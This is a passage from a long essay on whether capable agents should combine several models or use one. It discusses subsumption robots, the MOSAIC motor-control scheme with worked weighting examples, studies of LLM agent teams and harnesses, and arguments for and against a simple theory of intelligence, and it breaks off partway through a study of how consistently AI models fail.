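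The objection defeats the proof, but the conclusion could still be true. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that learning human-like intelligence is tractable, and accepts that nobody may ever find the right assumptions to build into a learner. Proving it either way would require a precise definition of human-like behaviour, which does not exist. Even if the proof were repaired, it wouldn't favour many models over one, because the theorem would apply to every program within the length limit, whether it was a single algorithm or a patchwork.

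## Do agents built from several models cope better than agents built from one?

Nobody has proved whether a capable agent should be a single algorithm or a combination of several, so the evidence has to come from designs that people have proposed and tested. Designs with several parts differ most in how they decide which part acts.

### Layers, societies and modules

In 1986 Rodney Brooks described a robot controller made of layers that each connect sensors to motors. The lowest layer stops the robot from hitting things. The next makes it wander, and the one above that sends it to explore places it can see in the distance. A higher layer can replace signals inside a lower one, so exploring overrides wandering. If the top layer fails, the robot still wanders without hitting anything. The designer builds these priorities in beforehand, so the robot never compares one layer against another.

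Brooks's robots had no central map, because he thought the world was its own best model. Richens and colleagues think later agents trained without explicit models have largely confirmed his view. But they add that some of those agents seem to have learned implicit models anyway, as one would expect from their theorem about world models.

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky describes a mind made of many agents that compete for control. A child's agent for playing with blocks supervises one agent that builds towers and another that knocks them down. The longer those two stay in conflict, the weaker their supervisor becomes compared with its rivals, such as the agents for eating and sleeping. A child who can't decide whether to build or knock down a tower therefore goes off to eat. The book's short essays don't specify the society precisely enough for anyone to run it as a program.

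Soar and ACT-R are cognitive architectures, working programs meant to account for all human thinking with one fixed set of parts. In Soar, rules propose actions and assign preferences to them. If the preferences don't determine which action to take, Soar treats the choice as a new problem, solves it, and stores the solution as a rule for next time. ACT-R learns how useful each rule is and usually applies the most useful one that fits the situation.

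In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom published a summary of what such architectures have in common, now known as the common model of cognition. It has separate modules for perception, movement, working memory, facts and skills. About every 50 milliseconds, the skills module selects a single action, which often only changes what is in working memory. Although the model divides the mind into many parts, it is a single theory that uses the same modules and cycle for every task.

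Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal for autonomous machines also has specialised modules. One module proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts what the actions would lead to, and a cost module scores the predicted outcome. A configurator prepares the other modules for the current task. LeCun suggested that people have only one world-model engine, which they reconfigure for each task. This would let tasks share knowledge, and might explain why people can consciously work on only one problem at a time. But he left open how the configurator learns to break a task into steps, which is much of what a general agent has to do.

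### Predictors that choose controllers

Wolpert and Kawato (1998), in *Multiple paired forward and inverse models for motor control*, proposed an explicit formula for choosing among models. (Daniel Wolpert is a neuroscientist, not the David Wolpert of the no free lunch theorems.) They wanted to explain how people handle so many different objects. For example, someone who picks up an empty can that looks full starts with too much force but corrects it almost at once.

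In their scheme, the brain contains many modules, each pairing a predictor with a controller. The predictor takes the current state and a motor command and predicts the next state. The controller takes the desired next state and produces a motor command to reach it. Every predictor makes a prediction at every moment, and the more accurate the prediction, the more influence its controller has.

Only the controllers in use produce results, so the robot can't use results to judge the idle ones. If it is lifting a jug badly, its error shows that something is wrong but not which idle controller would do better. The robot can, however, compare all the predictions with what happened, whichever controller was in charge.

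Haruno, Wolpert and Kawato (2001), in *MOSAIC Model for Sensorimotor Learning and Control*, developed the scheme and ran the first simulations. Write dᵢ for the error of module i's prediction, σ for the amount of noise the model expects, and pᵢ for the weight the module has before the movement starts. The module's new weight is

wᵢ = pᵢ · exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ pⱼ · exp(−dⱼ² / 2σ²)

Suppose the household robot lifts a jug it can't see into. It has one module for empty jugs and one for full jugs, with equal starting weights. The empty-jug predictor is wrong by 0.5 and the full-jug predictor by 1.5, and σ is 1. The two exponentials are 0.88 and 0.32. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the empty-jug controller calls for 4 newtons and the full-jug controller for 12, the robot applies 0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × 12, or about 6.2 newtons.

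σ determines how strongly the formula favours the model with the smaller error. With σ = 0.5, the same errors give weights of 0.98 and 0.02, and with σ = 2 they give 0.56 and 0.44. (Wolpert and Kawato's 1998 formula has no 2 in the exponent, so it gives 0.88 and 0.12 with σ = 1, but this only changes the scale of σ.) In the first version of MOSAIC, somebody had to tune σ by hand.

The starting weights come from what the robot sees before it moves. Suppose the jug looks full, so the full-jug module starts with a weight of 90%. The table shows what happens if the jug is really empty and the predictors keep making the errors above.

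| Readings after the lift begins | Weight of the empty-jug module | Force applied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 11.2 N |
| 1 | 23% | 10.1 N |
| 2 | 45% | 8.4 N |
| 3 | 69% | 6.5 N |
| 4 | 86% | 5.1 N |

In the table, the weights carry over from one reading to the next. The 1998 version used only the latest error, so a noisy reading could make it switch modules unnecessarily. Haruno and colleagues added estimates of how likely one situation is to give way to another. When the object in the hand changed every 200 steps, the new method's error was less than half the old method's. When the object changed every 50 steps, the new method was slightly worse.

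The same weights control how much each module learns. A module with a weight of 0.73 makes 73% of the full correction for its error, so the module that already predicts best in a situation learns the most from it. Modules that start out almost identical gradually specialise, after which learning about kettles hardly disturbs what the robot has learned about jugs.

In the main simulation, an arm followed a set path for 30 seconds while the object in its hand changed every five seconds. The three objects had masses of 1, 5 and 8 kilograms and differed in springiness and damping. Three modules started with random settings. After 200 trials, the predictors' settings corresponded to masses of 1.00, 5.01 and 8.00 kilograms, and the controllers' to 1.07, 5.01 and 7.87. The controllers were less accurate because their training depended on how well the predictors divided the objects among the modules.

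The researchers also trained the system to associate each object with a shape. They then showed it the light object's shape but put the heavy object in its hand. The light-object module was in control before the movement, and the heavy-object module took over soon after the movement began, much as in the example of the can that looks full.

Blending the controllers let the system handle objects it had not been trained on. After training on four objects, it was tested on a new one whose properties mixed theirs in proportions of 15%, 20%, 35% and 30%. The modules' average weights were 14%, 25%, 33% and 28%, and the arm did about as well as it had with the familiar objects.

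The result is impressive, but the task suits the method. The force needed to move each object is its mass times acceleration, plus its damping times velocity, plus its stiffness times displacement. Averaging the forces for the four objects therefore gives exactly the force needed for an object with their average properties. Haruno and colleagues expected worse results for objects with properties outside the range of those four. They also gave the system a perfect model of its own arm, and the main simulation had one module for each object.

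### Blend, switch or gate

Blending can fail badly when the right action isn't an average of the candidate actions. If one controller steers a robot to the left of a pillar and another steers it to the right, the average drives it into the pillar.

Kumpati Narendra and Jeyendran Balakrishnan had already built a control system with several models that avoids this. As Wolpert and Kawato describe it, the 1997 system also pairs predictors with controllers, but it gives full control to the controller whose predictor has the smallest error. The weights are 1 and 0 whether the errors are 0.5 and 1.5 or 0.99 and 1.01. In the second case, MOSAIC would divide control almost equally.

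This rigidity let Narendra and Balakrishnan prove that the system stays stable when it controls an unknown linear process that doesn't change over time. For the proof, they had to give up learning in the controllers and most of it in the predictors, so somebody had to supply suitable controllers in advance. Wolpert and Kawato let their modules start from scratch, but acknowledge that engineers who need stability and safety could not accept this.

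People seem to blend models, at least in some tasks. Haruno and colleagues describe an experiment by Philipp Vetter and Daniel Wolpert in which volunteers learned to point at a target with normal and with rotated visual feedback. When they couldn't tell which applied, they pointed somewhere in between instead of acting on the more likely possibility. Other evidence suggests that people keep separate modules. Someone who wears distorting goggles needs many movements to adapt but often recovers very quickly after taking them off, as if switching back to an old module. After enough practice, even the feel of the goggles without their lenses can bring back the adapted movements.

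Another way to divide the work is a mixture of experts, which Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and colleagues introduced in 1991. A separate network, the gate, uses the input to set how much weight each expert network gets. In 1993 Hiroaki Gomi and Mitsuo Kawato used a gate for the same task with the arm and the three objects. It learned the task, but only with difficulty, and MOSAIC later did better with fewer adjustable parameters. Wolpert and Kawato concluded that it was "a formidable and hopeless task" for a single gate to divide up all the possible situations in any real problem.

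That judgement hasn't held up outside motor control. Many large language models now contain mixture-of-experts layers, in which a gate sends each fragment of text to a few experts out of many. This is useful mainly because the other experts don't have to run. MOSAIC needs a prediction from every module at every moment, so a robot with 1,000 modules would make 1,000 predictions before each command, whereas a gate could select eight modules and leave the rest idle. But developers train the gate and the experts together as a single network, so whether such a system contains one model or many depends largely on how "model" is defined.

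The same is true of MOSAIC's pairs, because predictors and controllers can use the same joint probabilities, as Zhu notes. Suppose a robot has lifted jugs 100 times, 50 times hard and 50 times gently, and the jug rose quickly in 45 of the hard lifts and 15 of the gentle ones. From this record, a predictor can calculate that a hard lift makes a jug rise quickly 90% of the time, and a controller can calculate that 75% of quick rises followed a hard lift. One network that learned the whole record could serve as both predictor and controller.

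Whether to separate knowledge is therefore a practical question, with good arguments on both sides. Wolpert and Kawato argue that people deal with distinct objects and settings, so separate modules are an efficient way to represent the world. They also point out that even 32 modules, each on or off, have over four billion combinations, enough for a new behaviour every second of a lifetime. Zhu argues that a generalist agent should acquire reusable knowledge instead of a separate model for every environment and task. A robot with separate modules for jugs and kettles would have to learn twice that wet handles are slippery.

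### Teams of language models

Language models have made it easy to compare single agents with teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team. In an independent team, members work alone and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns the work and combines the results. In a decentralised team, members discuss the problem with one another. A hybrid team has both a coordinator and some discussion between members.

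The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team consisted of copies of one model. All combinations used the same prompts and tools. Teams and single agents had the same limit on total steps, so each team member had fewer steps than a single agent. The table shows average success rates, rounded to the nearest point.

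| Benchmark | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on web research (35%) and office tasks (66%). The average relative change from using a team was −0.3% across all benchmarks and kinds of team, but this average includes an 81% improvement in finance and a 70% decline in Minecraft.

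The records of what the agents did suggest why. A financial question divides naturally, so one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. A single agent had to do these one after another and covered too little. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although the lookup was instant and everyone could already see the inventory, and it used much of its budget on messages.

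Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The journal version is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). They report that their formula picks the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they held back, compared with 20% for random choice.

The general rule is less well supported than the gains and losses themselves. The held-back combinations came from the same six benchmarks, so the 87% doesn't show how well the formula would do on a new kind of task. The full formula accounts for 37% of the variation in success on held-back data, but a much simpler one using only the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents accounts for 36%. The 45% threshold is the point at which two terms in the formula cancel out, and one of those terms could easily be zero. In web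 research and command-line tasks, single agents scored well below 45%, yet adding a coordinator didn't help.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the threshold on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with another language model playing the customer. Their team had a coordinator who talked to the customer, an agent who used the database and an adviser on company policy. Across about 7,950 conversations, the team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 comparisons that met their basic checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it did worse by an average of 28 percentage points. In two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. Without its budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that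 models read and write) as the single agent typically did.

However, this team had a serious flaw. The coordinator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and when it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but didn't run the full test on it. Replacing the model that played the customer also turned the tie into a 10-point win for the team. The study is therefore good evidence that a plausible team can do much worse than one agent, but weaker evidence about teams in general.

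Coding agents have similar trouble. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says that the best ones lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs, which she attributes to a lack of social intelligence. If she is right, better training in teamwork could change the results. A narrower division of labour can also help. Yang and Shi cite a 2026 study by Kang and colleagues in which adding a specialised checker to a customer-service agent raised the rate at which it succeeded in four out of four attempts by 6 to 12 points.

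### One model in two harnesses

A single model's score can also depend heavily on its harness, the software that passes it observations, carries out its actions and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives an example. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error.

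ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so they still fit. The table shows scores at several reasoning settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
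|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did better at the lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest setting with the Standard harness. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the one that scored 62.7%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect two months earlier for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from only its past moves and brief notes. When this record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest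 in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra are consistent with this result.

The model still matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

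These results show how much an agent depends on the fixed parts around its main network, especially its memory. But both harnesses ran the same model, so the gap between them isn't evidence that an agent needs several models.

Astra also built its own models. In another harness, where it could write and run code, it made a set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat, a third for moving patrols and a fourth to check its predictions against what it saw. An agent can therefore start with one general model and build several specialised ones without a designer choosing them in advance.

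### What the comparisons can't show

Each of these experiments compares particular designs, so none can show that the best possible team is worse than the best possible single agent. In the studies by Kim and colleagues and by Yang and Shi, the team members were copies of one model with different roles, so they probably shared many blind spots. A team of models with different knowledge might gain more from working together, as MOSAIC's modules do.

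Yang and Shi cite a 2026 theoretical argument by Tran and Kiela that, with a fixed amount of thinking, a single agent that makes perfect use of everything it has read is at least as efficient as any team. A message from one agent to another can't contain more about the task than the material it summarises, so an agent that has all the material could always do what the recipient does. Real models don't make perfect use of long records, though, so an agent that sees only a good summary may sometimes reason better than one that has the full record.

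The tests also cover a small part of what a general agent would face. ARC Prize notes that its games, unlike the real world, are deterministic and have fixed goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The strongest models Kim and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest available. If the study's conclusion about capable models is right, teams of newer models should gain even less on the same tasks.

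### A rule for combining models is also a theory

MOSAIC weights its modules by Bayes' rule, assuming that prediction errors follow a bell curve. AIXI uses the same rule to weigh programs, so a robot with two modules for jugs updates their weights just as the robot in the hall updated the weights of its two hypotheses about a lamp.

AIXI uses its weights to average predictions and then looks for the action with the best expected result, whereas MOSAIC uses its weights to average the actions themselves. In the pillar example, a planner that used MOSAIC's weights would predict that driving straight ahead leads to a collision whichever module is right. It might also lift a jug slightly to find out how heavy it is before moving it over a laptop. MOSAIC learns how heavy the jug is only as a side effect of lifting it.

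A single formula can therefore yield an agent with many models, as bounded optimality also shows, so such agents aren't evidence against the claim that one theory can specify an ideal agent.

Some versions of the claim that engineers can build one design that works everywhere require a single undivided controller. Those versions would be wrong if the best agents turn out to need separate modules for balance, language and planning. The evidence so far is mixed. Modules helped the simulated arm, but a single language model often did as well as a team of its copies or better. A design with modules is still one design if the same parts and the same rule for choosing among them work in every environment, as supporters of the common model hope.

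How strongly agents built from several models challenge the claim that one theory can explain existing agents depends on where the rule for choosing among the models comes from. Brooks's priorities are specific to one robot, so a theory of that robot has to list them, whereas MOSAIC's formula is the same for a jug, a kettle or a tennis racket. For teams of language models, the 45% threshold was an attempt at a general rule, but its failure with one customer-service team suggests that nobody yet has a reliable one. If every new environment required a new rule for combining models, and no short procedure could find it, that would be strong evidence against a single theory, regardless of how many models each agent contained.

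## Is there a simple theory of intelligence to be found?

A short rule for combining models in any environment would be one part of a simple theory of intelligence. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the conceptual breakthroughs coming before the engineering. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, compared the human mind to a Swiss army knife, with separate tools for the problems our ancestors faced.

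Salamon and colleagues use these two views to define the "intelligibility of intelligence" as the extent to which efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles. Efficiency matters because the dispute is about agents that run on real brains and real computers. Nobody disputes that a program for Solomonoff induction is simple, since it fits easily into 100 lines of Python, but it needs unlimited computing power.

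### Evidence from brains, cultures and early AI

If intelligence follows from a few principles, evolution should be able to make an animal cleverer by adding more of the same brain tissue, much as engineers speed up a parallel computer by adding identical circuits. If intelligence is a collection of tricks, each improvement needs a new trick. Salamon and colleagues compare such a collection to a phone book, because no simple edit turns the first half of the Manhattan directory into the second. They cite correlations between brain size and intelligence among people, among rats and across species as evidence for simple principles. But a larger brain could also have room for more tricks, so the correlations are weaker evidence than they seem.

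Complex learning also evolved separately in several groups of animals, including octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. This suggests that it isn't very hard to evolve, at least for descendants of the flatworm-like ancestor we share with octopuses. Evolving that ancestor may have been the hard part. Nervous systems might arise by accident on very few planets, and we would still find ourselves on one of them, because the other planets would have no observers.

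Other evidence is mixed. People are very good at vision and navigation but struggle with long mental arithmetic, and they often handle abstract problems by reusing abilities such as visual imagery. Salamon and colleagues infer that specific abilities evolve more easily than general ones, but that enough specific abilities can add up to something close to general intelligence. Human societies became more capable through general inventions, such as the scientific method, and specific ones, such as potato farming. AI research up to 2010 had progressed through both general tools, such as Bayesian networks, and special tricks, such as Google's algorithm for ranking web pages.

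They concluded that the evidence weakly favoured simple principles, but called this conclusion extremely preliminary. If intelligence does rest on simple principles, they argued, human-level AI is more likely to come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning, and people are more likely to be able to understand it. Progress would be gradual if intelligence is a collection of tricks, and the resulting systems would be black boxes.

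Since then, AI developers have used a general method to build systems whose workings nobody can read, a combination that fits neither of Salamon and colleagues' two options well. Large language models are black boxes, and their progress has depended heavily on more hardware. But their developers used much the same training method for law, chemistry and programming, rather than writing a separate set of tricks for each.

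### Momentum and fitness

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness. A ball's momentum is its mass times its velocity, so a 2 kg ball moving at 3 metres per second has a momentum of 6 kg·m/s, whatever it is made of. Evolutionary fitness, which is roughly how well an organism survives and reproduces, has no such equation. Thick fur makes an Arctic fox fitter, but would make a desert fox less fit. The concept is indispensable in biology, even though a biologist would need to describe an animal's whole body, its genes and its surroundings to calculate its fitness from its traits.

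Ngo thought that intelligence was more like fitness, but that many people working on the theory of agents treated it like momentum. His main reason was that every known example of intelligence is messy, including people, animals and neural networks. He accepted that people's success in domains they didn't evolve for is evidence against his view. But an animal can also be fit in a new environment, and this doesn't make fitness any easier to formalise.

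He doubted that there is a simple theory of intelligence to be found, and he didn't count AIXI as one. The laws of physics are simple and may determine everything a fox does, but nobody would call them a simple description of foxes, because no biologist could work out a fox's behaviour from them. He thought that brute-force definitions of intelligence, such as AIXI, fail as simple theories for the same reason.

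Abram Demski, one of the two authors of "Embedded Agency", replied that he also thought rationality was more like fitness, but that this was no reason to give up on a theory. Biologists have a theory of evolution even though they can't write down an equation for the fitness of any particular animal. They have also built further theories on the concept, such as kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. Its central result, Hamilton's rule, is that a gene for helping tends to spread if

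rB > C

where C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number the relative gains, and r measures how closely related the two are. For full siblings, r is 1/2. If an animal gives up one offspring so that its sibling can have three more, then rB is 1.5, which is greater than 1, and the gene spreads. The rule is simple, although biologists have to measure B and C separately for every species and situation.

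Another participant in the discussion doubted that people could build much on concepts like this. A programmer who adds two numbers in Python never has to think about the circuits that do the addition, because the result is almost always exactly right. This reliability lets people build one idea on another. But theories of rationality might be only about as precise as explanations of why the Industrial Revolution started in England, which help with closely related questions but can't support a long chain of reasoning. Demski answered that an argument can be reliable without precise predictions if it depends on only a few assumptions, each very likely. Computer security works this way, since engineers don't usually need an exact model of the attacker.

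By 2020, Ngo thought the disagreement was really about how much people can learn from the limiting case of unlimited intelligence about the AI systems they will build. He later wrote that he had come to hold something very close to the view he had criticised. He now thought that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

His change of mind is not much evidence by itself. Demski's reply is a better reason to doubt the original argument, because kin selection shows that a field can have a simple theory about a quantity that has no simple formula. A theory of intelligence might similarly consist of short rules that need long, messy inputs. But this would be a weaker theory than the one for momentum, and someone who knew the rules would still have to study each agent to predict what it will do.

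### Understanding fire without predicting the embers

In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that people can understand intelligence in principle. They first note that people have often been wrong to claim that something is beyond science. As late as 1903, for example, the physicist Lord Kelvin thought living things depended on a vital principle as well as physical and chemical forces.

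Their second argument is that intelligence shows regularities. Fire burns in similar ways in many places, which was a clue that it had a common cause, whereas last week's winning lottery numbers have no deeper explanation. Similarly, roughly the same human genes produced both makers of stone axes and designers of nuclear reactors, without humans having to evolve a brain area for reactors, while bees can build hives but not dams.

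This is good evidence that human brains contain something general, but it doesn't show how simple that thing is. Every healthy person also has an immune system that can fight diseases it has never encountered, and immune systems are very complicated. Part of the explanation may also lie outside the brain. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people succeed mainly because knowledge builds up over generations, and someone who grew up alone wouldn't invent a reactor.

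The third argument is that there is something to understand between the level of neurons and that of everyday psychology. Some people with amnesia tell the same joke, word for word, each time a nurse comes in. A stable calculation in the brain must be producing the joke, and it should be possible to find out what that calculation is. Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares point to progress researchers have already made. Information theory provides exact answers to questions that once seemed purely philosophical, such as what makes one hypothesis simpler than another. Engineers also fully understand the principles behind Deep Blue, because people wrote its code by hand. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so it is weak evidence about general agents.

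Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful about language models. A model's behaviour might come from machinery in a thousand different places, so there may be no short and complete description of how it works. They compare this to a burning log. We may never predict which bit of wood will be the first ember to float away, but we know what fire is and can use it. ChatGPT might remain unintelligible even after decades of study, but they think this would be little evidence about whether intelligence itself can be understood.

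### Arguments that no theory is possible

Some critics think intelligence can't be formalised at all. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued in 2022 that nobody can list an organism's opportunities for action in advance. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or hold a door, and its future uses depend on objects and purposes that don't exist yet. They argued that an algorithm is limited to the categories it starts with, so it can't discover new opportunities the way organisms do.

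However, an agent doesn't need the list. If the household robot could predict how rigid objects behave, it could work out that a screwdriver would hold a door open, even if its program never mentioned doorstops. A use that depends on something the robot can't represent, such as magnetism, is harder to work out because the robot would need to form a new concept from what it observes. Neural networks do something like this when they learn to recognise images using features that no designer specified. A theory of how agents learn also doesn't have to list everything they might learn, just as the theory of natural selection doesn't have to list every possible animal.

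Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith extended their earlier argument against machine intelligence in a 2023 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, but that the brain is a complex system and no mathematical model can predict such a system well enough to emulate it.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith's book shows at most that no known mathematics can do this, yet they conclude that no mathematics ever could. Turing's proof about programs that never finish is a real impossibility argument because it derives a contradiction from assuming that a solution exists. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. They rely partly on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, and accept that mathematicians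 will discover new types of model.

Rapaport also rejects the demand for perfect prediction. Human drivers aren't perfect, and they get by with incomplete models of the road. A model that included everything would be too slow to use. An AI system also doesn't have to copy the brain's inner processes to match human abilities.

These replies are a good defence of the possibility of general AI. Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger point about explanation, that small errors in a model of a complex system can grow exponentially. In the logistic map that Touchette and Lloyd simulated, errors grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step, so an error of one thousandth becomes as large as the system's whole range after about 17 steps. No theory of an agent this sensitive to small errors in the model could predict its actions far ahead. But the equation for the logistic map is only a few symbols long, so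 a system can be unpredictable in detail and still have a very simple theory.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, July 2026) makes a different objection. Bakshi, a lawyer, lists 23 constraints on general intelligence and argues that they can't be reduced to one another because they belong to different levels of description. The argument extends the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1974 account of sciences such as economics. Fodor argued that the laws of economics can't be rewritten as laws of physics, because coins, shells and cheques have no physical property in common that makes them all money.

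Bakshi looks for the constraints in AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Symbol grounding, the connection between an agent's symbols and the things they stand for, matters in all four. An AI researcher might ask whether a model's words connect to anything except other words. Anthropologists find that people build concepts from bodily experience. A court couldn't accept a witness whose words had no connection to shared events, and a market couldn't coordinate traders whose beliefs didn't refer to real goods. Bakshi keeps a constraint only if every general intelligence would need it, it doesn't follow from another constraint, it operates at its own level, and at least two independent traditions support it. These tests reduced the list from 30 candidates to 23.

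Bakshi concludes that neither a single advance in architecture nor scale alone can produce general intelligence. This doesn't follow from the constraints being irreducible. Economics doesn't reduce to physics, but one invention, such as the printing press, can change both what people can make and what they can sell. Natural selection is an even better counterexample, because it is a single process with a short description, yet it produced the bodies, brains and social instincts from which all the human abilities on Bakshi's list developed. If Bakshi is right about levels, explaining general agents will require several vocabularies, but producing a general agent might still require only one method.

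### A short method with a long result

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" is the best-known argument for relying on a single general method. As Bakshi summarises it, computation has driven progress in AI more reliably than knowledge built in by hand. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers tried to build in what people know about the task, but general methods based on search and learning overtook these hand-built approaches as computers got faster.

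People sometimes cite Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" as evidence that intelligence is simple, but Sutton thought the contents of minds were hopelessly complex. He concluded that designers should build in only the methods that can find those contents, and stop trying to write the contents down themselves.

The basic step that trains a neural network shows how short such a method can be:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

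Here θ is the list of the network's parameters, L measures how badly the network does on the training data, and η sets the step size. Each step moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces L fastest, and the computer repeats this many times. Working training programs are longer, but people can read them. The trained network is much harder to read, since one with 32 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 64 gigabytes.

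The size of the file doesn't settle whether a simple account of the network exists. A room contains an enormous number of air molecules, yet a short equation relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature. Researchers have found some regularities of this kind in language models. As developers add parameters, a model's loss tends to fall along a power law,

L ∝ N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters. If α is 0.08, a model with ten times as many parameters has a loss about 17% lower. This is a simple and useful law about what training produces. But it predicts only an average over all the text, and two models with the same loss could differ in whether they can add fractions or plan a journey.

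People could therefore have a complete theory of the training method and still know very little about the agents it produces. Salamon and colleagues' two options leave out this possibility, and it weakens the inference from the success of general methods to the explanation claim. Sutton's argument is evidence that one method can build capable agents, but explaining those agents would take a further theory, such as one that ranks them by a single kind of ability or predicts their behaviour from a goal.

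### Uneven abilities

The simplest of these theories would rank agents by a single ability. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but argue that such a ranking doesn't work because there are far too many possible goals and environments to combine into one scale without arbitrary choices.

Which of two systems counts as more intelligent can depend on how their abilities are weighted. Suppose one system scores 9 out of 10 for language and 2 for handling objects, and another scores 5 for both. If the two abilities count equally, the first system wins by 5.5 to 5. If handling objects counts for 70% of the total, the second wins by 5 to 4.1. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem, since its weights depend on the choice of programming language.

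Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern. An image classifier might recognise thousands of kinds of object but mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They don't think such a mistake shows that the system lacks intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. They cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that some classifiers that seem to fail absurdly are responding consistently to real patterns that people can't see. We can also infer much less from a language model's high IQ score than from a person's. In people, the score may go with other abilities, but we can't assume that it does in a system that works so differently.

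This is a strong argument against a single scale, but a single mechanism can produce very uneven abilities. A robot that has practised in 10,000 kitchens and ten gardens will probably be much better at washing up than at weeding, even if it uses the same learning rule for both. A simple theory of learning could predict this unevenness, but it would need a long description of what the robot had practised.

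### Consistent goals or a hot mess?

A theory could also try to explain an agent by its goal. If a system fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal, anyone who knows that goal should be able to predict the failures. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI failures are consistent in this way. The study came from an Anthropic fellowship programme, and its title refers to an earlier suggestion by its senior author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, that more intelligent agents behave less coherently.

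The researchers gave each question to the same model at least 30 times, with different random seeds. They then split the error into squared bias and variance, measured across these attempts instead of across different samples of data. Their main measure, which they call error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value near 1 means its mistakes are almost entirely inconsistent.

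For programming tasks, they checked each attempt with software tests. A test counts as 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. If a model passes a test with probability p, its average error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)², and its variance is p(1 − p). The error-incoherence for a single test is therefore p.

| Chance of passing the test | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
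|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

So a model that fails a test less often automatically becomes more "incoherent" on it. Across many tests, though, the measure can distinguish models with the same success rate by how consistently they fail. A model that always passes half its tests and always fails the others scores 0, while a model that passes each test half the time scores 50%.

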